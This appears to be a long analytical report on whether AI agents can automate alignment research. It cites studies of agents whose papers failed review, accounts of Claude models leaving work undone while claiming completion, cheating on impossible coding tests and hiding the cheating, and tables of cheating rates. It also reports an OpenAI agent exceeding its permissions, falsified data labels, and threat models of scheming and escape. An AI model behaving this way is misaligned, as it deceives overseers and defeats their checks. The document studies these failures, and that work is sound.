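The evidence is thin. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own way of answering each question. Some of the core team were publicly sceptical that runaway self-improvement was close, which they acknowledge could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. These problems make it hard to say how often agents would fail, but they don't change the outcome for these two papers, which the conference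 would have rejected without review because both were over the page limit.

OpenAI's September 2026 claim to have built a "research intern" is compatible with these results because it covers only well-defined tasks. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues also gave their agents the parts of research that people still do at OpenAI, such as assessing the results, and those were the parts the agents did badly.

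### Why agents do better with a score

A score lets an agent make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of being good. After 150 attempts, the agent has about a 95% chance of having found at least one good idea, and a reliable score will identify it. Without a score, the agent has to recognise the good idea itself. If it can't, and chooses at random, it has only a 2% chance of picking a good one.

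Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might compensate for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. This depends on scoring the ideas accurately. If the score is flawed, the same search will find the trick that best exploits the flaw, as the agents in the April study did.

A score also shows whether a small change helped, so an agent that moves from 0.31 to 0.34 has reason to keep going. When a reviewer keeps rejecting an agent's paper, the agent still has to work out what is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews listed fatal objections among many minor ones, and that the agents gave both similar weight.

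Much of the judgement in research comes before there is a result to score, such as deciding what evidence would settle the question, whether the data are suitable, and when an approach has failed badly enough to start again. In the two Anthropic studies, people made most of these decisions before the agents began, by choosing the problem and building the tests.

Training may widen the gap, because developers can grade code that has tests more accurately than work that needs judgement. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that current models oversell their work mainly because developers grade hard-to-check tasks poorly.

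AI reviewers could eventually supply the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The problem Wen and colleagues chose, learning from weak supervision, offers another possibility. If agents found a reliable way to do this, people could use it to train AI systems to judge work that has no clear test. But the agents' method made the model worse when researchers moved it from chat to code, so it is not yet ready for this use.

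### Overselling on difficult work

Greenblatt's account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is less favourable than either Anthropic study, but it describes one expert's experience with unusually hard tasks. He often left agents running for long periods on work that was difficult to check and close to the limit of their abilities. He thinks these conditions made their faults more common and easier to see.

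In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It called this an "additive approach", which hid how much it had left undone. When he asked whether it had really made the change, it answered that it had not. Getting it to finish the work took several more prompts.

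Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts of a large task and claimed to have finished, though it usually admitted the truth as soon as Greenblatt asked directly. When an AI reviewer pointed out the missing work, it would make up excuses, such as a lack of time. Greenblatt tried requiring it to write that it had worked through a checklist before it could stop, but it sometimes wrote this when it hadn't.

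He saw much more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, though he had also started giving it tasks that made cheating more likely. It cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks. In one project, he asked a model to combine several attempts at improving a score, one of which involved blatant cheating. The model knew this but did not mention it until he asked, after he had wasted time on the combined version.

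Adding a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the reviewer often accepted what the first AI had written about its own work, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what sort of cheating to look for. He estimates that the measures he designed for his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Setting them up required his judgement, and he thinks a general version would have worked less well.

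Greenblatt's models behaved worse than the agents in the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran. Kirgis's agents used a newer model, Opus 4.8, and were explicitly told to check one another's work, either of which might explain the difference. Three runs on two questions may also have been too few to reveal cheating that happens only on some tasks. The findings are otherwise similar. Greenblatt found that models often call a difficult result impossible without good reason, much as the agent on the table question did, and that they treat a budget as an excuse to stop early.

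He guesses that this apparent-success-seeking comes mostly from a loose collection of habits left by training, and does not think it is part of a hidden plan. He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the exact behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone. These forecasts apply to tasks as close to the limits of future models as his were to the limits of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so better performance on the old tasks would not be enough to fulfil them.

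But Greenblatt thinks similar misalignment will very likely persist on the very hard-to-check tasks that a handoff would depend on. He is somewhat sceptical that commercial pressure alone will fix it there.

### Cheating rates and the newest models

AI companies publish some measurements of these faults in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that they cannot complete honestly and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. It then repeats the experiment with an instruction not to cheat. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces the results:

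| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests that each comes from few attempts, perhaps 40. If so, the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is probably real, but a five-point gap would be a difference of only two attempts. The default rate for the Opus models did not change. All Things How quotes Anthropic's overall verdict on Opus 4.7 as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior".

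Telling a model not to cheat does not always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, gives the rates at which models cheated on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but a similar instruction raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.

The testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 45%, because a model can cheat and then admit it, or claim success without trying to cheat. The false claim may be worse for people relying on an AI researcher, since they could throw the result away if the model admitted to cheating. GPT-5.5 also did badly on a test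 of expert knowledge. When it failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time, instead of declining or being partly right, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7.

A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so much on tests that its capability was hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model fails more than half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports an estimate of either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. METR's tests are unreliable above 16 hours. METR concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, and praised OpenAI for catching and reporting the cheating.

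Newer models look better on their developers' own tests. In its system card, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated audit. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service it shouldn't, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. That rate is far below 45% partly because most everyday tasks can be done honestly. It also leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

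OpenAI designed a test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, never did.

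Outside tests found more problems. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cites simulations by the UK AI Security Institute in which the same model took malicious actions up to 12% of the time. In those cases it was unclear whether the model had permission to use the internet. The post also reports that Apollo Research caught the model falsifying data labels in 0.17% of simulated research tasks. That is rare, but 100,000 such tasks would include about 170 with falsified labels, which people would have to find among the rest.

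OpenAI notes in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer reports that OpenAI probably could not catch the model if it deliberately underperformed.

A good result for one model may not hold for the next. Another LessWrong post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, pointed out that GPT-6.1 already existed and argued that some of the behaviour OpenAI presented as better alignment might be a warning sign. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI's testing worked, but the previous model's good behaviour on a similar measure did not carry over.

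### Did safety work cause the improvement?

A new model is usually more capable than the last and has had different safety training, so comparing the two cannot show which difference changed its behavior. Sometimes the extra ability explains most of the change. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, which Greenblatt thinks is mostly because it can work with five times as much text at once. The tendency to stop usually appeared late in a long job, so the new model got more done first. He thinks the underlying fault improved only moderately.

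More ability does not reliably make a model behave better. The default cheating rate on impossible coding tasks stayed at 45% across three successive Opus models, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the less capable models before it. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that letting their agents reason more before acting improved the literature reviews and the writing but did not fix the main failures. Opus 4.7 did respond much better to an instruction not to cheat, but that could come from safety training or from a general improvement in following instructions.

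The stronger evidence comes from experiments that keep the model the same and change only its safety training. The August study did this for ten faults. Small models that started with a fault showed less of it after about 30 minutes of targeted training, including on tests the agents had not seen. A general gain in ability cannot explain these improvements, especially as some of the models became worse at following instructions.

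Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan of having each generation of AI help align the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model. Sonnet 5 could change the model only by writing training data. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, which contained only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

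This is good evidence that a fairly small amount of safety training can change how a capable model behaves in an audit. It is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere, because Sonnet 5 chose its data to do well on that same audit. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They might not if that training rewarded the model for work that only looked finished.

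The Astra result is harder to interpret. The critical LessWrong post argues that OpenAI's data are consistent with training away known failures one at a time while the underlying problem remains. If that is right, safety work caused the fall from 48% to zero, but the improvement may be limited to situations much like the test. A pessimist could accept that the effect is real and still think the work lays little groundwork for automated alignment research.

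The experiments therefore suggest that safety training deserves some credit for reducing faults that people can measure. They do not yet show that it makes an AI better at the work Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, teaching only one to report its work honestly and try hard on difficult questions, and having expert reviewers assess both without knowing which is which.

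## Could AI researchers that are not scheming still get alignment wrong?

An AI researcher could have no hidden aims, report every experiment honestly and still wrongly conclude that its successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that a whole research programme could go wrong this way. People might check its results at length, find them convincing and release a dangerous system.

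They are concerned with a programme that has failed but seems to have succeeded. They set aside deliberate sabotage by a scheming AI. They also set aside the possibility that the programme finds no way to align the next system, because people would then at least know that it had failed.

### The estimate that decides whether to go ahead

In their version of the plan, agent N and human researchers work together to align agent N+1. This work must produce an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate of the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming, based on all the evidence. "Calibrated" means that, over many such estimates, about one in a hundred systems given a 1% chance of scheming would turn out to be scheming. The assessment could be a formal report or just one person's judgement. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys agent N+1, which then helps to assess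 agent N+2.

If agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess agent N+2.

Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable AI is aligned, because that would require giving it a real chance to do serious harm and seeing what it did. Researchers must use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and readings of a model's internal states. They then have to decide how much each result reveals about the AI's behaviour when the stakes are real, and combine the results into one number. Both steps are hard to check, and so is the choice of which research to do, since an assessment can also fail because nobody studied the right question.

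Even in the early rounds, when people still set the goals and put the assessment together, the agents would make many small judgements in tasks that look purely technical. An agent that tries to provoke misbehaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret the response and what to report, and each choice affects what people later conclude.

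Later the agents would invent the measures as well as try to raise scores on them, and would write more of the assessments themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at this stage to a funding body that reviews the results of a grant. If an agent invented a flawed measure of honesty, every later study that tried to raise scores on it would inherit the flaw.

### Why reviewers might miss an AI's mistakes

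Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, so the argument needs a reason to think AI systems would be worse. One reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval. Suppose an agent starts out making a hundred kinds of mistake, and reviewers notice ninety of them. Training on the reviewers' ratings might remove those ninety and leave the other ten. The agent's papers would be much better than before, but reviewers would not find the mistakes that remained.

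In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports seeing something like this on a small scale. AI reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging a project when the agents working on it had already been using regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. He presumes that work shaped to satisfy one kind of review also gets past a slightly different kind. This is one person's impression, and it covers only AI reviewers.

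AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might notice that. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent could give a test away in ways that a human reviewer would never check.

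The volume of work makes review harder still. Agents that produce many more papers will make more mistakes in total, and reviewers will be under pressure to read faster. Eventually the research might depend on arguments that people cannot follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. That last problem probably matters least for early AI researchers, which would work at about the level of human experts.

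These are reasons to expect trouble, but they don't measure it. Human experts easily rejected the papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues, but reviewers of new alignment research will seldom know the question as well as those experts did.

A more direct test would measure how often safety researchers catch planted mistakes. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving them faulty research, or a faulty model, without telling them about the fault. If they missed fairly simple flaws, people would have little reason to trust them to catch subtle ones. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form and isn't seriously pursuing it.

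### Why trial and error might not correct the mistakes

Scientists have often been wrong for a long time without lasting harm. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led them to give it up. Scientists correct such mistakes when they can test a claim, see it fail and try again. They do this better in physics than in psychology, where claims are harder to test.

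Alignment researchers may not get to try again, because if an assessment is too optimistic, the company could deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the institute, describes a general trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may show little about how it affects patients.

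Capabilities researchers can move gradually from one kind of feedback to the other. Griffin's example is an AI that learns to make money. Its developers could start with a pretend trading account, then use a real one, and finally judge the AI by the value of a company it runs. The risks grow at each stage, but a failure costs money and the developers can learn from it. Capabilities researchers can also judge a research idea by waiting to see whether it improves a model's test scores. Alignment researchers can't deploy a misaligned superintelligence and then adjust its training after the catastrophe. If this difference persists, AI systems could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, even if the alignment problem is solvable.

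How serious this problem is depends on how much one generation of AI resembles the next. A reader of Griffin's note pointed out that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with smaller steps between models as companies release them more often. If that continues, methods that worked on one model are more likely to work on the next, and people may discover a mistake while it is still survivable. Continuous progress would not help with a flaw that stays hidden until a system is powerful.

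Engineers who test physical AI systems also have a partial answer. In the forum discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one such engineer explained that they can list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many the tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they missed. This replaces part of one large judgement with a measurement. The engineer accepted that the method cannot show whether a test is relevant to alignment, and thought the hardest cases would be those in which a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

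### Ten studies that agree

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues ask readers to imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, and that together seem to show that the risk is low. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, for instance that training selects a human-like character for the model to play. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

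These numbers are illustrative and original to this report. Suppose people initially think there is a 30% chance that a system is scheming. Ten studies then all report "safe", which each would do with probability 0.9 if the system is not scheming and 0.45 if it is.

If the studies are independent, each report halves the odds of scheming, because a scheming system is half as likely as a non-scheming one to produce it. The odds start at 3 to 7 and fall to 3 to 7,168 after ten reports, a probability of about 0.04%.

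Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies cannot detect scheming, and each reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whatever the truth. A scheming system can then pass all ten in two ways. It can be lucky ten times, or the assumption can be false. Compared with a system that is not scheming, its chance of passing is

0.8 × (1 ÷ 1,024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201

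Multiplying the starting odds by 0.201 gives a probability of about 7.9%, which is 190 times the first answer. A company willing to accept a 1% risk would deploy the system if it relied on the first calculation, but not if it relied on the second.

| Studies, all reporting "safe" | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 20.5% |
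| 3 | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 7.9% |

The gap between the true risk and a careless assessment of it is small for one study and very large for ten. After about five studies, more research of the same kind hardly changes the true risk, but it keeps making the careless assessment more favorable. This is a problem for a plan that relies on AI systems to produce a lot of research quickly.

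The example also understates the difficulty, because it supposes that people know about the shared assumption and how likely it is to be false. Copies of one AI have the same weights and training data, so they may share assumptions that nobody has written down. The connections between studies can also be too complicated to find by comparing two studies at a time, and they can change. For example, if a new agent learned to steer its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at once.

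People in other fields have met the same problem. One commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues compared it to investors treating related risks as separate. Another described the models that banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. The bankers had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how defaults were related, so their models worked until prices fell. This second commenter doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody using the models had a reason to question how they framed the problem.

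### An AI that tries and is not good enough

AI researchers could produce bad alignment research because they care more about seeming to succeed than about succeeding, or because they work hard but aren't good enough at it and make innocent mistakes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, calls the first an alignment problem and the second a capabilities problem.

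Wei Dai suggests that an AI that tries to solve alignment but gets it wrong could be more dangerous than one that doesn't try, because people are less likely to notice the problem. An AI that doesn't try will also cut corners on easy tasks, where users can see what it has done, and many already complain about this. If developers fixed that fault, their AI systems would seem well aligned but still couldn't reliably solve hard alignment problems, and would produce solutions that look good to people and to themselves.

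Asking such an AI whether it is sure, or training it to confess, would not help much, because it would not know that it was wrong. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai argues that leaders are quite likely to allow a system's release without solving a problem that is obscure or hard to understand. His list of problems he has tried to draw attention to, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if they are to help with safety research.

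His distinction doesn't show how likely the second case is. Present agents do badly at open-ended research, but people can see this. The danger he describes would come later, if AI systems became able to convince experts before they could get the answers right.

### Poor work that looks good

Greenblatt expects something like this, and in the same post for Redwood Research he predicts a period he calls "Slopolis", in which even highly capable AI systems do sloppy work in areas that are hard to check and try to make it look good. They may not know that their work is poor. He leaves open whether the cause would be mostly a lack of ability or mostly a lack of effort, so his forecast covers both of Wei Dai's cases. More capable systems might still have this problem, because developers might be unable to grade the work accurately enough to train them to do it well.

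Slopolis is one of several deliberately exaggerated futures that Greenblatt uses to think about alignment. In another, AI systems cheat blatantly and people usually find out afterwards. In others, they scheme, with or without being caught. In the most hopeful, good behaviour carries over to new tasks. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought blatant cheating might be the main problem. By April 2026, he considered Slopolis more likely around the time AI systems fully automate AI research.

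That forecast depends on how developers build the systems. Current models reason largely in text that people can read, which makes scheming less likely. Greenblatt thinks that before AI research is fully automated, developers will probably let models reason or store memories in a form that people can't read. If they do, he would worry much more about scheming. He also expects to worry about it a great deal once systems are far more capable than full automation requires.

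John Wentworth had described a similar future fifteen months earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), which criticised research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming. He thought most of the danger lay elsewhere. In his story, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a plausible answer that doesn't work. The team cannot test the answer without building a superintelligence, and has little idea how to judge it because all its experience is with current models. The company adopts the answer and lets its AI systems improve themselves, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

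In several of Wentworth's variations, the team tries to be careful. Someone asks the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal, and it produces reassuring arguments with fatal gaps. Someone examines its internal states and correctly concludes that it is not scheming, which doesn't make the proposal any better. Someone else devises a test to separate real solutions from slop, but the test turns out to measure something else. He expects this last mistake to be common in fields that researchers don't yet understand deeply.

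Wentworth supports the story mainly by extrapolating from how AI companies behave now, and he gives no probability for it. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of the research Wentworth criticised, agreed that the research had limits but still thought it deserved a substantial share of safety work. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement, over how likely early scheming was and how hard it would be to fix, but had never really debated it.

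Greenblatt says his concern is much like Wentworth's, except that he is more hopeful that some company employees would notice the problem and that people could reduce it. This difference matters a lot to a pessimist, because there is little point in preparing for slop that nobody can recognise. If some people can recognise it, better tests and reviewers could prevent the outcome both writers fear.

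A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues made a milder forecast. People would know that some of the AI-made research was bad without knowing which parts, so they would trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones, and the main problem would be slow progress rather than false confidence.

If people let each of the ten "safe" reports cut the odds of scheming by a tenth instead of a half, the chance would fall from 30% to only 13%. The company would not deploy the system, and it would have gained little from the research. But this caution protects only people who were worried to begin with. An executive who started out thinking that the chance of scheming was 1% would still deploy the system, because such weak evidence would not change his mind.

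### Starting with research that people can measure

Jan Leike accepts much of this description and is still optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, written in January 2026, he says his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to get better results on hard-to-check tasks and made little progress. The team doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that extra reasoning doesn't help on the tasks for which it had reliable answers, so its methods had nothing to improve.

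He doesn't think automation has to wait for a solution, because researchers have already found ways to measure progress in much of their field. They can score methods for learning from a weaker teacher, audit commercial models automatically, and test safeguards against scheming by having an AI attack them. For other topics, he suggests writing a marking scheme, letting agents try to score well on it, and revising it until they can no longer easily cheat.

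Leike also suggests ways to handle agents with poor research taste. Developers could train them on examples of good taste, let them try many ideas and keep only the best results, or have them repeat the most interesting experiments many times. If none of this worked, automating the engineering alone would still let people do far more, since his team spends very little of its time on decisions that depend on taste. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would rather lose 10–25% of their staff than their AI tools.

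Agents have since done well on measurable problems of this kind, most clearly in Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten known faults. These results support Leike's view that automation can start early, but they don't show that the measurable part of the field is enough. A decision that takes a researcher little time can still determine whether a year of work was useful.

In a reply to Leike's post, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the institute's paper, argues that science is trustworthy largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, this protection would be much weaker.

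Pfau also doubts that people can separate the hard-to-check part from the rest. An agent that writes a new program decides how to organise it, which results to plot and which patterns to mention. Checking all those decisions twice would be impractical. He expects the decisions to get worse because models can currently learn what a clear explanation looks like from human examples. Once they do work that no person has done, they will depend more on ratings of what people happen to like.

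His first objection weakens Leike's suggestion that agents should repeat important experiments. Repetition will catch chance results but not a mistake that every copy of the agent makes, just as adding a twentieth study doesn't lower the risk in the table. His second objection is harder to assess, because many small decisions about layout and plotting could be slightly wrong without changing the conclusion.

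### Open problems in training and checking judgement

Bowkis and colleagues think agents have to learn to do hard-to-check tasks well the first time, and they see two possible ways to teach them. They don't conclude that people should give up on automated alignment research.

Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, which researchers call generalisation. For instance, they might want an agent that can design experiments to test whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. The agent might learn a lot about how models behave. But if the tests don't measure honesty, it will have learned to predict the wrong thing, and people who can't judge its experimental designs won't find out.

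The institute's researchers argue that models' good writing doesn't show that good judgement will come with more general training, because people can easily tell good writing from bad, so developers could train for it directly. To rely on generalisation for harder tasks, researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or some way to judge those tasks after all. Greenblatt is more hopeful. He thinks that if AI systems aren't scheming, very general methods for carrying good behaviour over to new tasks would probably solve most or all of the problem.

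The other way is scalable oversight, but when people split a hard judgement into smaller ones, some of those will still be hard. A person might have to decide how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately flawed model gives about whether agent N+1 is scheming, and experts could disagree. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

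Combining the pieces may be harder. The usual method for a debate between two AI systems treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so one broken step is enough to reject it. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities that depend on one another. No existing method does this satisfactorily, so a person could judge each of the ten studies correctly and still arrive at 0.04%.

The institute's researchers propose experiments that people could run on present models. Most use questions that are hard for the people being tested but have known answers:

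- People who are not experts in a subject could judge work in it with AI help, and experts could then mark their judgements.
- Agents could continue a research project from its early notes and code, and researchers could compare the results with what the original team achieved.
- Agents could forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine evidence that is not independent.
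- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tried to find them with AI help. This would show which errors get past which kinds of review.

They also suggest having an agent regularly produce a few new studies designed to capture what thousands of earlier ones found. Researchers would score the new studies by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People could then read a few papers closely instead of skimming thousands. But if the original studies all relied on a false assumption, the new ones would score best by reproducing it. Readers would still be more likely to notice the assumption with so few papers to read.

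Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, have since helped found a nonprofit that relies heavily on automation. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported its launch in June under the name Sequent, and it is now called Resolution. The founders hope that mathematical theory will help them reject bad research. They explain in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that an idea would have to survive both an attempt at proof and an experiment, which are likely to fail for different reasons. Their proofs will cover only simplified cases, so even a correct proof would leave room for doubt. They want to raise $100–150 million at first, much of it to pay for AI labour, but they say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming.

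### More credit for work on judgement

For a pessimist, this argument lowers the value of work that only makes AI researchers truthful. If an AI has a 30% chance of having good enough judgement, its chance of meeting all four requirements for a trustworthy researcher cannot exceed 30%, however honest it becomes.

Truthfulness is still worth the effort because it makes judgement easier to check. If an honest agent lists its assumptions, reviewers may notice that ten studies share one. Someone in the discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues has been building software that shows each study's hypothesis, data and assumptions side by side, so that people can discount related results together. They had not yet found a version they wanted to use themselves.

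Work gains most if it tests how well AI systems and their reviewers judge research, or if it produces evidence of a different kind from what people already have. In the ten-study example, an eleventh study that relied on the same assumption would lower the chance of scheming only from 7.92% to 7.91%. An equally good study that didn't rely on it would lower the chance to 4.1%. If researchers instead tested the assumption itself, and cut the chance that it was false from 20% to 2%, the chance of scheming would fall to 0.9%, below the company's 1% limit for going ahead.

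## Why do some pessimists give this work no credit?

Some pessimists think present safety work is worth nothing as groundwork, however well people do it. In the credit model, this is true if AI systems never do the decisive research, if present work can't make them trustworthy, or if trustworthy systems would fail anyway. Few pessimists dispute that companies will try to use AI systems as researchers. They argue that the attempt will fail because of the systems themselves, the people directing them, or the way each system shapes the next.

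### An AI that could help would already be dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. According to their online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" contains their answer to the suggestion that people direct AI to solve the problem. Yudkowsky had given up on a human solution well before the book. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", on 1 April 2022. The announcement was ostensibly a joke, but Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment or even try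 very hard.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would settle for a powerful AI that completed one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem has a solution. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But no such textbook exists, and people have to succeed on their first try with a system that could kill everyone.

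Yudkowsky objects to relying on automated researchers to write the textbook. He argues that if a careful company builds an AI that is too weak to be dangerous, a careless company can still build a dangerous one six months later. To be useful, the careful company's AI must prevent that, which requires doing something people are not close to being able to do themselves. He thinks no AI is both strong enough to do this and weak enough to be safe without special precautions.

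Yudkowsky considers alignment research one of the more dangerous jobs to give an AI. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he lists what the AI would need to understand, including AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways AI systems fail. Much of this knowledge would also help it escape from its developers.

Soares thinks that doing the research could change what the AI wants. To do some kinds of research well, a person has to keep asking what she is trying to achieve and why, and she may discover that she never cared about a goal she had taken for granted. An AI that asked the same questions might settle on goals that nobody intended. If he is right, developers can't simply train the danger away, because it comes from a habit that the AI needs for its work.

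Yudkowsky also doubts that people could tell the AI's good proposals from its bad ones. He points out that effective altruists spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about AI risk and still couldn't tell who was right, even though he considers both of them honest. He expects people to do worse with "aliens who are possibly lying". He compares judging a proposal from an AI much smarter than people to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not know why the air comes out cold.

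If all this is right, present safety work can't lay the groundwork for automated alignment research. Its methods might make weak AI systems honest, but those systems couldn't solve alignment, and the methods would fail on any system capable of solving it.

Carlsmith replies that an AI alignment researcher only needs to be as good as top human experts, and that such a system should be easier to align than a superintelligence. He expects a superintelligence to be more likely to scheme, better at defeating tests, harder to supervise, and better at finding plans no human has thought of. An expert-level system might not need long-term goals of its own, because each AI could do a limited task with a near-term goal even though alignment researchers as a group aim at a distant result.

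If these systems did scheme by default, he thinks people might detect the scheming and train it away, or use possible schemers only for research they can check very thoroughly. He says this last option should scare people and they should look for a different plan first. On the dangerous subjects, he accepts that a narrower job would be safer, but the ordinary training of leading models already includes material on psychology and computer security. He thinks the extra risk from putting these models to work on alignment is worth taking.

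Carlsmith notes that Soares's view makes strong predictions about what science people can do without scheming AIs. The evidence so far is slightly against that view. Anthropic's agents found better ways of reducing known faults than experienced researchers had proposed, and the misconduct people caught was cheating on scores, not plotting. But Soares means open-ended research at the level of top experts, which agents still do badly, so nobody has tested his predictions where they matter most.

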